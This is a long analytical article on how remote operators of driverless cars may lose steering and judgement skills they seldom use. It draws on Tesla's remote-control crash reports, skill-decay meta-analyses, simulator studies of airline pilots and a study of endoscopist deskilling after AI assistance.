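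Remote driving in support of an ADS could be just as regular if companies plan it that way. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, imagine a driverless lorry that travels between two depots. The ADS handles the motorway, and a remote driver can take over on the streets at either end. A driver who did several of these stretches in a shift would get steady practice. The driver could take over while the lorry is moving, before it reaches the difficult stretch, whereas Hans and Walter argue that a remote assistant can help only once it has stopped. Taking over on the move saves time, but the driver needs an accurate understanding of the traffic from the first second.

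Hans and Walter consider remote driving better suited than assistance to roadworks and other temporary changes, because a person can drive through them. They accept that it needs a faster and more stable connection. They base their view on the design of the two systems rather than on road tests, and Hans works at Vay, which gives him an interest in the conclusion. Even if they are right, remote drivers would get this practice only until the ADS could manage the streets near the depots. After that, they would take over only when something went wrong.

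### Last-resort control at Tesla and Waymo

Tesla's remote assistants are already in roughly that position. The company told Markey that they normally give advice, change a waypoint, restart a system or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. An operator may take direct control only "after all other available intervention actions have been exhausted". According to Tesla's letter, the car must be moving at 2 mph or less, though another passage requires a standstill. The ADS must grant access, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. It then limits acceleration and caps the speed at 10 mph. Direct control is meant for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to reach it.

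Tesla's operators receive classroom and behind-the-wheel training, rehearse realistic cases in simulation and must pass a team leader's evaluation before they start work. The company prefers applicants with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience, and it audits selected sessions every week. In its letter, Tesla describes direct control as rare but doesn't give a figure for how often it happens, and it mentions no requirement that operators steer a car at set intervals to stay qualified.

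An operator probably could not learn remote driving from rescues alone. If each rescue involves 50 metres of driving, which is a guess because Tesla has published no distances, an operator would need 8,000 rescues to cover the 400 km over which Vay's trainees made most of their progress. The comparison is rough, because 50 metres of awkward manoeuvring probably teaches more than 50 metres of straight road, and an operator limited to 10 mph does not need everything that Vay's drivers learn. Even so, an operator's skill at direct control must come almost entirely from training, and it has to last from one rescue to the next.

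Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car requires much less of the operator. When a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane.

With the steering angle fixed, the operator does not have to steer continuously. They still have to judge whether the shoulder is clear, whether the angle will take the car onto it, and when the car has gone far enough. These judgments depend mainly on situation awareness.

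The table compares these two arrangements with Vay's. Its delay distances all assume a 300-millisecond round trip, a figure none of the three companies has reported for its own remote control.

| | Vay's remote drivers | Tesla's last-resort control | Waymo's tool for stopped cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Ordinary trips | After every other option has failed | A car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road |
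| Top speed | 35 mph in the two field studies | 10 mph | 2 mph |
| Steering | Continuous | By the operator, while in control | Fixed angles |
| Distance covered during the delay at top speed | 4.7 m | 1.3 m | 0.27 m |
| Practice at the controls | On every trip | Training, plus an undisclosed number of rescues | Training only, as of February 2026 |

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17 of them. Two turned out to involve a remote operator at the controls, and a third such crash followed in a later batch. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* gives the details:

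- **July 2025, Austin:** The ADS would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- **January 2026, Austin:** A safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- **May 2026, Houston:** A car needed help to get out of a dead-end residential road. It went onto a grassy slope, and as the operator continued the recovery, it struck what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

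The two Austin cars had no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

The number has since grown. In November 2026 Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, reported in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that, according to NHTSA's data, a remote operator was driving in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported since July 2025. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. Tesla left the remote operator out of the relevant field in two of the reports, so a search of that field alone will miss them. Motorhead found no crash with a remote operator driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but neither company's assistants drive its cars, so those reports don't show how well they would do it.

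The Tesla crash reports do not show that the operators were out of practice. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but a successful intervention never produces a crash report. Five crashes in ten interventions would be alarming, while five in ten thousand might be a lower crash rate than most people have in car parks. Tesla has not disclosed how many interventions its operators have made, so the rate cannot be calculated.

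It is also not known when each operator had last steered a car remotely, or how good the connection was. The July 2025 crash happened a month after Tesla opened its service in Austin. Unless the operator had trained long before, the skill had little time to decay, so incomplete learning is at least as plausible an explanation. An experienced operator could also have hit the fence if the connection was bad.

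The crashes also seem to have had different causes. The one in which the car accelerated, turned and mounted a kerb could well have been a control error, like those Vay's trainees made in their first hours. Delay can hardly explain the collision with the tree stump, because at 2 mph a car moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. If the stump was hidden from the cameras, more steering practice wouldn't have helped the operator see it, although a more cautious operator might have stayed off the grass. The operator who hit the barricade may have failed to see it, to judge the distance or to stop in time.

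Tesla logs all remote actions. The company could presumably use these records to count rescues, measure the time since each operator's previous one, and find how often rescues ended in contact with something. If operators with long gaps between rescues did worse than equally experienced colleagues with short gaps, on similar manoeuvres and connections, that would be evidence of skill decay in the job itself.

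### Reducing the skill that rare control requires

When an employer adds last-resort control to an advice job, operators again need a skill that the rest of the job doesn't maintain. The employer can train them more often or design the control so that using it safely takes less skill.

A low speed limit is the simplest measure. It shortens the distance covered during the delay, gives the operator more time to think and makes a collision less severe. But it does not prevent collisions. In all three crashes that Electrek describes, the car was moving more slowly than the 10 mph limit in Tesla's letter to Markey. On a fast road, a very low limit also leaves the car exposed for longer to traffic approaching from behind. The car needs about 22 seconds to cover 20 metres at 2 mph, but only four or five at 10 mph.

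Fixed steering angles go further by removing the continuous corrections that a delay disrupts, but the tool then works only for manoeuvres its designers foresaw. Waymo's tool can move a car onto a shoulder, but it would be little help on a dead-end road, where a driver may have to reverse and turn several times to get out.

A third possibility is shared control, in which the operator steers but the car checks each command before carrying it out. Hans and Walter give the example of automatic emergency braking that overrides a remote driver who is about to hit something. This might have stopped a car short of a fence or a barricade if its sensors had recognised the object. It would be less dependable when remote driving is a last resort, since in those cases the ADS has often stopped because it could not interpret the scene.

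Employers can also restrict direct control to a few people, as Waymo does with its event team. If a company has one rescue a day and 100 operators share the work equally, each goes about 100 days between rescues. If only five operators share it, each goes about five days. The company must then keep one of those five available around the clock. The other 95 only give advice and have no steering skill to maintain.

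The last option is to leave the car where it is and send someone to drive it away, which may become harder as vehicles change. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so an employee who reaches a stranded one cannot simply get in and drive. If this makes roadside recovery slower, Tesla will have more reason to let a remote operator try to move the car first.

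## How fast different kinds of skill fade without use

Nobody appears to have retested remote drivers after a long break, so estimates of how fast their steering skill fades have to come from other tasks. Psychologists have trained and retested people on many tasks, including juggling, golf putting, inserting breathing tubes, flying and driving a car. The most general figures come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

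### How researchers measure decay

A typical study compares a group's score at the end of training with its score after a retention interval. The tests may count seconds, errors or points, so a meta-analysis converts each change into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

d = (average at retest − average at end of training) ÷ standard deviation

A negative d means performance got worse. If a group of remote drivers averages 90 points on a steering test at the end of training and 84 six months later, with a standard deviation of 8, then d is −6 ÷ 8, or −0.75. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the average driver now performs like someone who ranked at about the 23rd percentile when training ended.

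The same six-point drop would give a d of −1.5 if the standard deviation were only 4. A large d can therefore result from very similar scores within the trained group rather than a dangerous loss of skill. It also does not distinguish points lost for a slightly crooked stop from points lost for a missed pedestrian.

### Why a retest can hide the loss

People relearn a skill while they are being retested on it. A driver who makes ten turns may misjudge the first badly and the second slightly, then make eight good ones. The average looks good, but in a rescue the driver may have only one turn to make. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) therefore used only the first trial of each retest where he could, but many researchers had published only an average over several trials. In a continuous task such as steering, people can improve even within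 the first trial, so it is still an imperfect measure of the skill they retained.

Tatel points out that the saying that a skill comes back like riding a bicycle describes relearning better than retention. He cites some very early experiments that psychologists ran on themselves. One of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. In experiments of this kind, the first attempts after the break were usually worse than the last ones before it, but regaining the skill took less time than learning it had.

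For *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, Ackerman and Tatel (2024) trained 150 people on two air traffic control simulations and two versions of a search task, then retested them after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing the same performances led to different, biased conclusions about decay, especially where relearning was involved.

People can also trade speed for accuracy. An operator who feels rusty may drive more slowly and make no more errors than before, so an error count would show no loss. Studies that measured both speed and accuracy often found quite different changes in the two. The correlation between them was only 0.16 in Tatel's data.

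The published averages probably understate how much skill people lose without practice. Of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, 378 showed people doing better after the break than before it. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 were longer. Some participants may also have practised during the break without the researchers reporting it.

### Loss over days, months and a year

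*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) collected 189 data points from 53 articles. It reports that skill loss grows from a d of −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use. A d of −1.4 means that the average person now does worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training. The paper incorrectly states that the average participant was by then performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, but d does not measure the percentage of performance lost.

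The increase was not steady. After removing 11 extreme results, which left 178 data points, Arthur and colleagues found an average d of −1.01 for breaks of one to seven days, −0.65 for one to three months and −1.27 for more than a year. About half of the data points involved breaks of a week or less, and only three involved breaks of more than a year. Each group also includes different tasks and people, so the figures do not show how a single skill fades over time. They support the conclusion that longer breaks bring more loss, but they are a poor guide to how much an operator would lose in a year.

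They also found an average d of −0.94 when the retest took place in the same conditions as training and −2.07 when the conditions differed, though the second figure comes from only four data points. If the effect is real, an operator who trained on a simulated car park may do considerably worse in a rescue on an unfamiliar street than a retest in the simulator would suggest.

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, had far more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. They covered only procedural skills with a motor component, which people demonstrate through physical action. They fitted a straight line to the results instead of sorting breaks into categories. On average, the loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed and on measures that combined speed and accuracy.

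### A worked example for three, six and twelve months

Suppose a remote driver moves to an advice-only job and stops steering over a video link. If each month without practice adds the same loss, then at the rates above the loss in accuracy would grow by 0.24 standard deviations in three months, 0.48 in six and 0.96 in twelve. The loss on speed and mixed measures would grow by 0.18, 0.36 and 0.72 over the same periods.

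These figures leave out the loss that happens early on. The fitted lines do not start at zero, because even studies with very short breaks found some loss on average. According to the fuller analysis in Tatel's dissertation, which uses nearly the same data, the starting loss is 0.25 for accuracy, 0.14 for speed and 0.58 for mixed measures. The full prediction for accuracy is therefore:

d = −0.25 − (0.08 × months without practice)

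The table shows Tatel's predictions, which differ slightly from the formula's results because they use unrounded rates. Each percentage is the share of the improvement made during training that would remain.

| Time without use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.48 (68% left) | −0.33 (83% left) | −0.77 (69% left) |
| 6 months | −0.72 (52% left) | −0.52 (72% left) | −0.96 (61% left) |
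| 12 months | −1.18 (20% left) | −0.90 (52% left) | −1.33 (46% left) |

After six months, the average former remote driver would steer about as accurately as someone who ranked at the 24th percentile of the group at the end of training. After a year, that would fall to the 12th percentile.

Tatel and Ackerman also estimated how long people take to lose half of what they gained in training: about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. Training improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, so half the gain is about 0.75. The starting loss accounts for 0.25 of that, and the remaining 0.5 takes a little over six months to lose at 0.08 a month. Mixed measures show a larger loss than accuracy in the table but take longer to lose half the gain, because training improved them much more, by 2.47 standard deviations.

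The assumption of linear loss becomes less safe as the break gets longer. Only 14 of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis were longer than a year. If accuracy kept falling in a straight line, people would lose the whole training gain soon after 15 months and then become worse than they were before training. That is implausible, so the loss presumably slows at some point. Tatel tried curved lines, but they fitted the speed and mixed data no better. They fitted the accuracy data better, but implied that people's skill recovers during part of the break, so he kept the straight line.

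Time without practice also explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy, 5% for speed and 15% for mixed measures, so two skills left unused for the same six months can fade by very different amounts. The table is a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about a particular skill, but one good retest of remote drivers would be more useful.

### Which rate might apply to driving

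Laboratory tasks account for much of the average rate of skill loss. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks, such as tracking a moving target or tapping keys, and by about 0.05 on real-world tasks. The predicted loss for real-world tasks starts slightly higher, so the two predictions are similar at three months. After a year, the predicted loss is about 0.9 standard deviations for real-world tasks, compared with 2.0 for laboratory tasks.

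His category for military and transport tasks includes flying, gunnery and driving a car, so it seems the closest match for remote driving. The estimated monthly loss of accuracy in this category was almost exactly zero. However, that estimate comes from 66 results and its margin of error includes the overall rate of 0.08 a month, so drivers may still lose accuracy over time. The 22 results for speed in the same category suggested a loss of about 0.14 a month, though this did not differ reliably from the rate for laboratory tasks.

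Skill at more complex tasks also tended to fade more slowly, especially when the tasks had many distinct steps. This may be because people put more effort into learning them. But the real-world tasks in Tatel's data were also more complex than the laboratory ones, so he could not tell whether the complexity or the real-world setting mattered. Remote driving is a complex real-world task, so its accuracy may decay more slowly than the headline rate, although this is an inference from other tasks.

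### Do motor skills outlast cognitive skills?

People often say that motor skills last while cognitive skills fade. If that were true, an employer could worry less about an assistant's unused steering than about unused judgement. The best-known support comes from Arthur and colleagues, who found an average d of −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive tasks. They defined physical tasks by demands such as strength and coordination, while cognitive tasks involved perception, problem solving or decisions.

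Those averages combine breaks of every length, so they do not show that cognitive skills fade at a faster rate. Measures of accuracy also made up about 87% of the cognitive data points, compared with 72% of the physical ones, and accuracy showed three times as much loss as speed. A rough calculation from these proportions suggests that this difference could account for about a quarter of the gap between physical and cognitive tasks. The rest may be real, or it may come from other features of the studies.

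Tatel and Ackerman's review shows that motor skills fade substantially within a year, but it leaves out purely cognitive tasks, so it cannot show which kind of skill fades faster.

Tatel partially replicated the 1998 study, applying the older method to studies published by 1998 but including only skills with a motor component. The table compares his results for accuracy with the original ones for all skills, with the number of data points in brackets.

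| Time without use | All skills: Arthur and colleagues | Motor skills, accuracy only: Tatel |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

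(The first figure in the first row excludes breaks of less than a day.)

Motor skills held up much better in the first week, but the studies with breaks of one to three months or more than six months showed no such advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the first column includes some motor skills, and the rows for long breaks contain few studies. Still, it suggests how the popular belief could have arisen. Tatel notes that an influential 1964 review by the psychologist Jack Adams concluded that people retain continuous motor skills well, but none of the studies in it had a break of a year or more. Two that Adams cited for this conclusion had breaks of only one to four weeks.

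The belief is therefore roughly right for a two-week holiday but unreliable for a year in an advice-only job. It also can't tell us how much faster an assistant's judgement fades than a remote driver's steering, because neither meta-analysis gives a rate for judgement alone.

### Why tracking, procedures and judgement may behave differently

Steering is a continuous tracking task. Psychologists who study retention call such tasks "open-looped" because they have no fixed beginning or end. (Engineers would call steering closed-loop control, because the driver uses feedback to correct errors.) A few minutes of steering contain hundreds of small corrections, so people get a lot of repetition in a short training session and many chances to recover during a retest. Both could make tracking appear durable, but only the repetition in training would help an operator in the opening seconds of a rescue.

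A procedure is a sequence of separate steps, such as checking the video link, asking the ADS for access and selecting a camera view before reversing. Each step may occur only once, and steering well afterwards does not make up for a forgotten step. An operator out of practice might therefore still hold a straight line but forget to check behind the car. Tests of procedures may also be more sensitive to small mistakes, as Arthur and colleagues point out, which would make the loss look larger than in tracking.

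Older studies mostly found that people retained continuous tasks better than procedures. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, with an average d of −1.04 for continuous tasks and −0.71 for procedures. They suspected this was because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also cognitive. Tatel found that accuracy faded at almost the same rate for both kinds of task. On mixed measures, procedures faded by about 0.14 standard deviations a month and continuous tasks by only 0.03. But the continuous tasks started with a much larger loss, so they are predicted to be better retained only after about six months. Most of the mixed results came from medicine and dentistry, where a single operation can include both kinds of task. He concluded that the distinction may matter less than earlier researchers thought. Remote driving also combines the two, so a test of it would need to score them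 separately.

How fast judgement fades is harder to estimate. To decide whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole, an assistant has to recognise it, recall what such patches have turned out to be and consider what would happen if the answer were wrong. Some of the cognitive tasks in the 1998 data were very different, such as memorising nonsense syllables. Arthur and colleagues did not set out to study perceptual skills, which people use to tell things apart and classify them by how they look, and suggested that others investigate whether these decay at a different rate. Reading a street scene depends heavily on these skills.

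Judgement may also get more practice outside work. People can go over a decision in their heads, and an earlier meta-analysis cited by Arthur and colleagues found that this mental practice helped with both kinds of task, but more with cognitive ones. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the break, so their figure for cognitive tasks reflects a stricter form of disuse than most assistants would experience. An assistant who drives to work also sees cones, cyclists and badly parked lorries on the way. This plausibly maintains some of the judgement the job requires, but it gives no practice at reading a scene through a vehicle's cameras or working out why its software has misread one. Evidence from pilots allows a closer comparison because they use both manual and cognitive skills in one job.

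### What overlearning changes

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a course requires trainees to park a car remotely once without a mistake, every later practice run is overlearning. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which Tatel cites, found that overlearning improved retention by a d of 0.63. At a loss of 0.08 a month, that gain would offset about eight months of decline, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

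The later reviews could neither confirm nor refute this. Only 30 of the 178 data points that Arthur and colleagues analysed included information on overlearning, and the amounts of extra practice varied little. They also questioned whether overlearning is anything more than further learning. People often reach their maximum accuracy early but continue to get faster and need less attention for the task. Two trainees can both have perfect scores even though one is concentrating hard and the other could talk while doing the task. Tatel adds that few people reach this second stage during training, except on fairly simple tasks or in settings such as the military, where recruits repeat some drills many times.

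Vay's trainees show why it is hard to choose a standard. The rate at which safety drivers took over from them levelled off after about 400 km, so by that measure any further driving was overlearning. A driver with 2,000 km of experience might keep the skill longer than one with 500 km, even if their takeover rates were much the same, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Such a test would need more than one retest, because extra practice could help in two ways. It could raise drivers' starting skill without changing how fast they lose it, in which case the benefit is a fixed delay. Or it could slow the loss, so that the advantage grows with every month away from the controls. Researchers would have to compare drivers with more and less practice after, say, three months and again after a year. They should use different drivers for each retest, because taking the first one is itself practice.

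## Evidence from pilots and endoscopists who work with automation

The general rates of skill loss pool different people doing different tasks, so they cannot show whether steering outlasts judgement in the same person. Airline pilots allow a closer look because each has learned to steer the aircraft, keep track of its position and work out what is wrong when an instrument malfunctions, and automation now does much of all three. For endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, AI has taken over part of the looking, but they still do all the handling of the tube themselves.

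### Four months without flying

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment on instrument flying, in which pilots rely on the cockpit instruments rather than the view outside. They trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive skills such as recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

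In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see the influence of this experiment in American flying rules. A pilot without passengers is allowed to fly by looking outside after almost two years without flying. The limit is six months under the more demanding instrument rules.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested pilots before and after a break from all flying, so their results show decay rather than a lack of training. But a remote assistant who works full shifts without ever steering is more like today's airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

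### Sixteen pilots with the automation switched off

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA to find out what this partial disuse does to a pilot's skills. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, including 623 in the past year.

The researchers took the automation away in stages. On a 747, the autopilot moves the controls. The flight director calculates the necessary control movements and displays them, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow them. The flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft along it and directs it to each new waypoint.

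To test hand-flying, the researchers left the route in the computer and compared flying on autopilot, hand-flying with the flight director, and hand-flying from the basic instruments alone. The pilots flew an arrival in all three conditions. In the two hand-flown conditions, they also flew an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the needle to the end of its scale. The table combines the course, speed and altitude errors.

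| Phase of flight | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not flown | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not flown | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying was rusty but largely intact. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever practised with both off.

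The missed approach fits this conclusion less well. Flying it on basic instruments, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with two of 32 when they had the flight director. (These figures match the paper's table and Werfelman's 2015 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, *Use It or Lose It*, but the paper's text reverses the two conditions.) A missed approach is busy, and the pilots' hand-flying seems to have held up worst when they had the most to do.

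For the navigation test, the researchers took away the flight management computer. The pilots had to find their way using radio beacons, a method that all of them had learned thoroughly and none still practised. All but one tuned the beacon and set a course to it correctly, and all but one had no trouble reaching it. The errors came later:

- Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. On average, the altitude errors in this test were nearly 4,700 feet.
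- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven missed the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot land has to start climbing away. Four of them flew at least two nautical miles to the east of it, and the others announced it three or more nautical miles too early or too late.
- Three descended below the published minimum altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

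Only one pilot completed the test without a mistake. Casner and colleagues attributed the mistakes to pilots failing to go back to the chart, check where they were and work out what came next. They did not blame forgotten equipment procedures, since nearly all the pilots could operate the beacon equipment. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

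The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, yet 12 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. These 12 included all five pilots who did not check the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working, and seven of the 11 who did. When the heading indicator went wrong, nine pilots diagnosed the fault and six went off course.

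The third fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the readings until they set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls when the aircraft is close to stalling. Eight pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, but the other eight had between four and 13. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training, and they did no better than the rest.

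About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% with the flight director and 7% on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). Mind wandering did not correlate significantly with errors in hand-flying.

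Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots retain the skill if they keep following the flight while the computer navigates, and lose it if they let their minds drift. If so, an operator could maintain a cognitive skill by actively supervising the automation, without doing the task by hand.

### Did the pilots lose these skills?

The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it cannot separate decay from poor initial learning or a lapse of attention. For navigation, decay is the most plausible explanation. All 16 pilots reported considerable early training with radio beacons, and on average they had flown several thousand hours, about a quarter of their total, in aircraft without a flight management computer. For instrument faults, decay is less clearly the explanation, because three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in recognising them.

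The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigate by beacon. Such pilots would presumably have made some errors too. Most of the participants had never flown to the simulated airport, Memphis, and the copilot was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions, which a real copilot would do. There is therefore no way to tell how many of the errors came from lack of practice and how many from the difficulty of the test.

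Task difficulty also affects the comparison between manual and cognitive skills. The pilots made errors on 34 of 336 assignments (10%) when they flew by hand on basic instruments, and on 27 of 160 (17%) when they navigated without the computer. That difference is real but not enormous, and the error rate for hand-flying the missed approach was higher than both, at 23%. Harder manual tasks might have led to a different conclusion. Counting errors also gives a speed 11 knots off the same weight as an altitude thousands of feet off, and it can count one oversight twice. For example, the four pilots who did not set the final approach course were the same four who flew east of the missed approach point.

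The correlations with mind-wandering come from only 16 people. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the navigation figure, so the link could be weak or very strong. Its direction is also uncertain, because the researchers measured the pilots' mind-wandering during the experiment, not over the preceding years. A pilot who was distracted that day would make more errors even if their skill had not decayed.

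Some later writers have read more into the study than it contains. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits it with finding that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30% over four months without practice, and uses this to model how often pilots should train. The formula is

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

where R is the level of skill, t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. A 30% loss in four months gives a λ of about 0.09 a month, and skill would then fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80% after two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues report no such decline and could not have measured one with a single test. An employer who borrowed this schedule for remote operators would be relying on a number without a source.

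### Pilots whose hand-flying had faded

Other studies have found that pilots' manual skill does suffer when they seldom use it. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups from one European airline. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Towards the end of a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director stopped working, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand.

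Seven of the captains (26%) strayed outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences, compared with two of the first officers (7%). The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically. The airline had chosen nearly all the pilots at random and put the test on their work schedules. This is an advantage over Casner's study, which relied on volunteers, because pilots who doubt their flying may be less likely to volunteer.

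The groups differed in more than recent practice. The captains were 20 years older on average and had been out of flight school for nearly 25 years. They flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on operational decisions, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

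Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, dealt with some of these problems by testing 126 randomly selected pilots. They tested captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets as four separate groups, so they could compare pilots of the same rank. Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Haslbeck led both studies, and they may share some pilots, so they are not clearly independent. But an earlier analysis by Ebbatson, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise, also found that flying in the weeks before a test mattered more than career hours.

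The disagreement with Casner's study is smaller than it looks, because Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the licence limit in the German study was stricter, at one dot of deflection. Pilots who are out of practice may fly less precisely without making gross errors. Casner and colleagues describe their own pilots, and those in a 2010 paper by Ebbatson and colleagues, in similar terms. Lost precision matters more when the margin is small. An aircraft half a dot off its path is still heading for the runway, but a remote operator steering a taxi past a fence may have only a few centimetres to spare.

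Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline licence, although they had rated their own skills higher. An employer who asks remote operators whether they still feel confident at the controls may therefore get a misleading answer.

These studies after 1971 show that pilots with little recent practice fly less precisely. Disuse is the most likely reason, but all of the studies compared different pilots at one point in time instead of following the same pilots as their practice declined.

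### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the live video, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

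*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

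Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

If AI caused this drop, handling the instrument every day did not protect the doctors' skill at looking and judging. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the markers and searched less attentively without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping, but this does not show that doctors search less once the AI is off.

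The study's main weakness is that other things changed when the AI arrived. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that busier, more tired doctors might also find fewer growths.

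The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

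With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, even though AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in randomised trials. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that AI could not make up for it. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain much of the apparent loss of skill.

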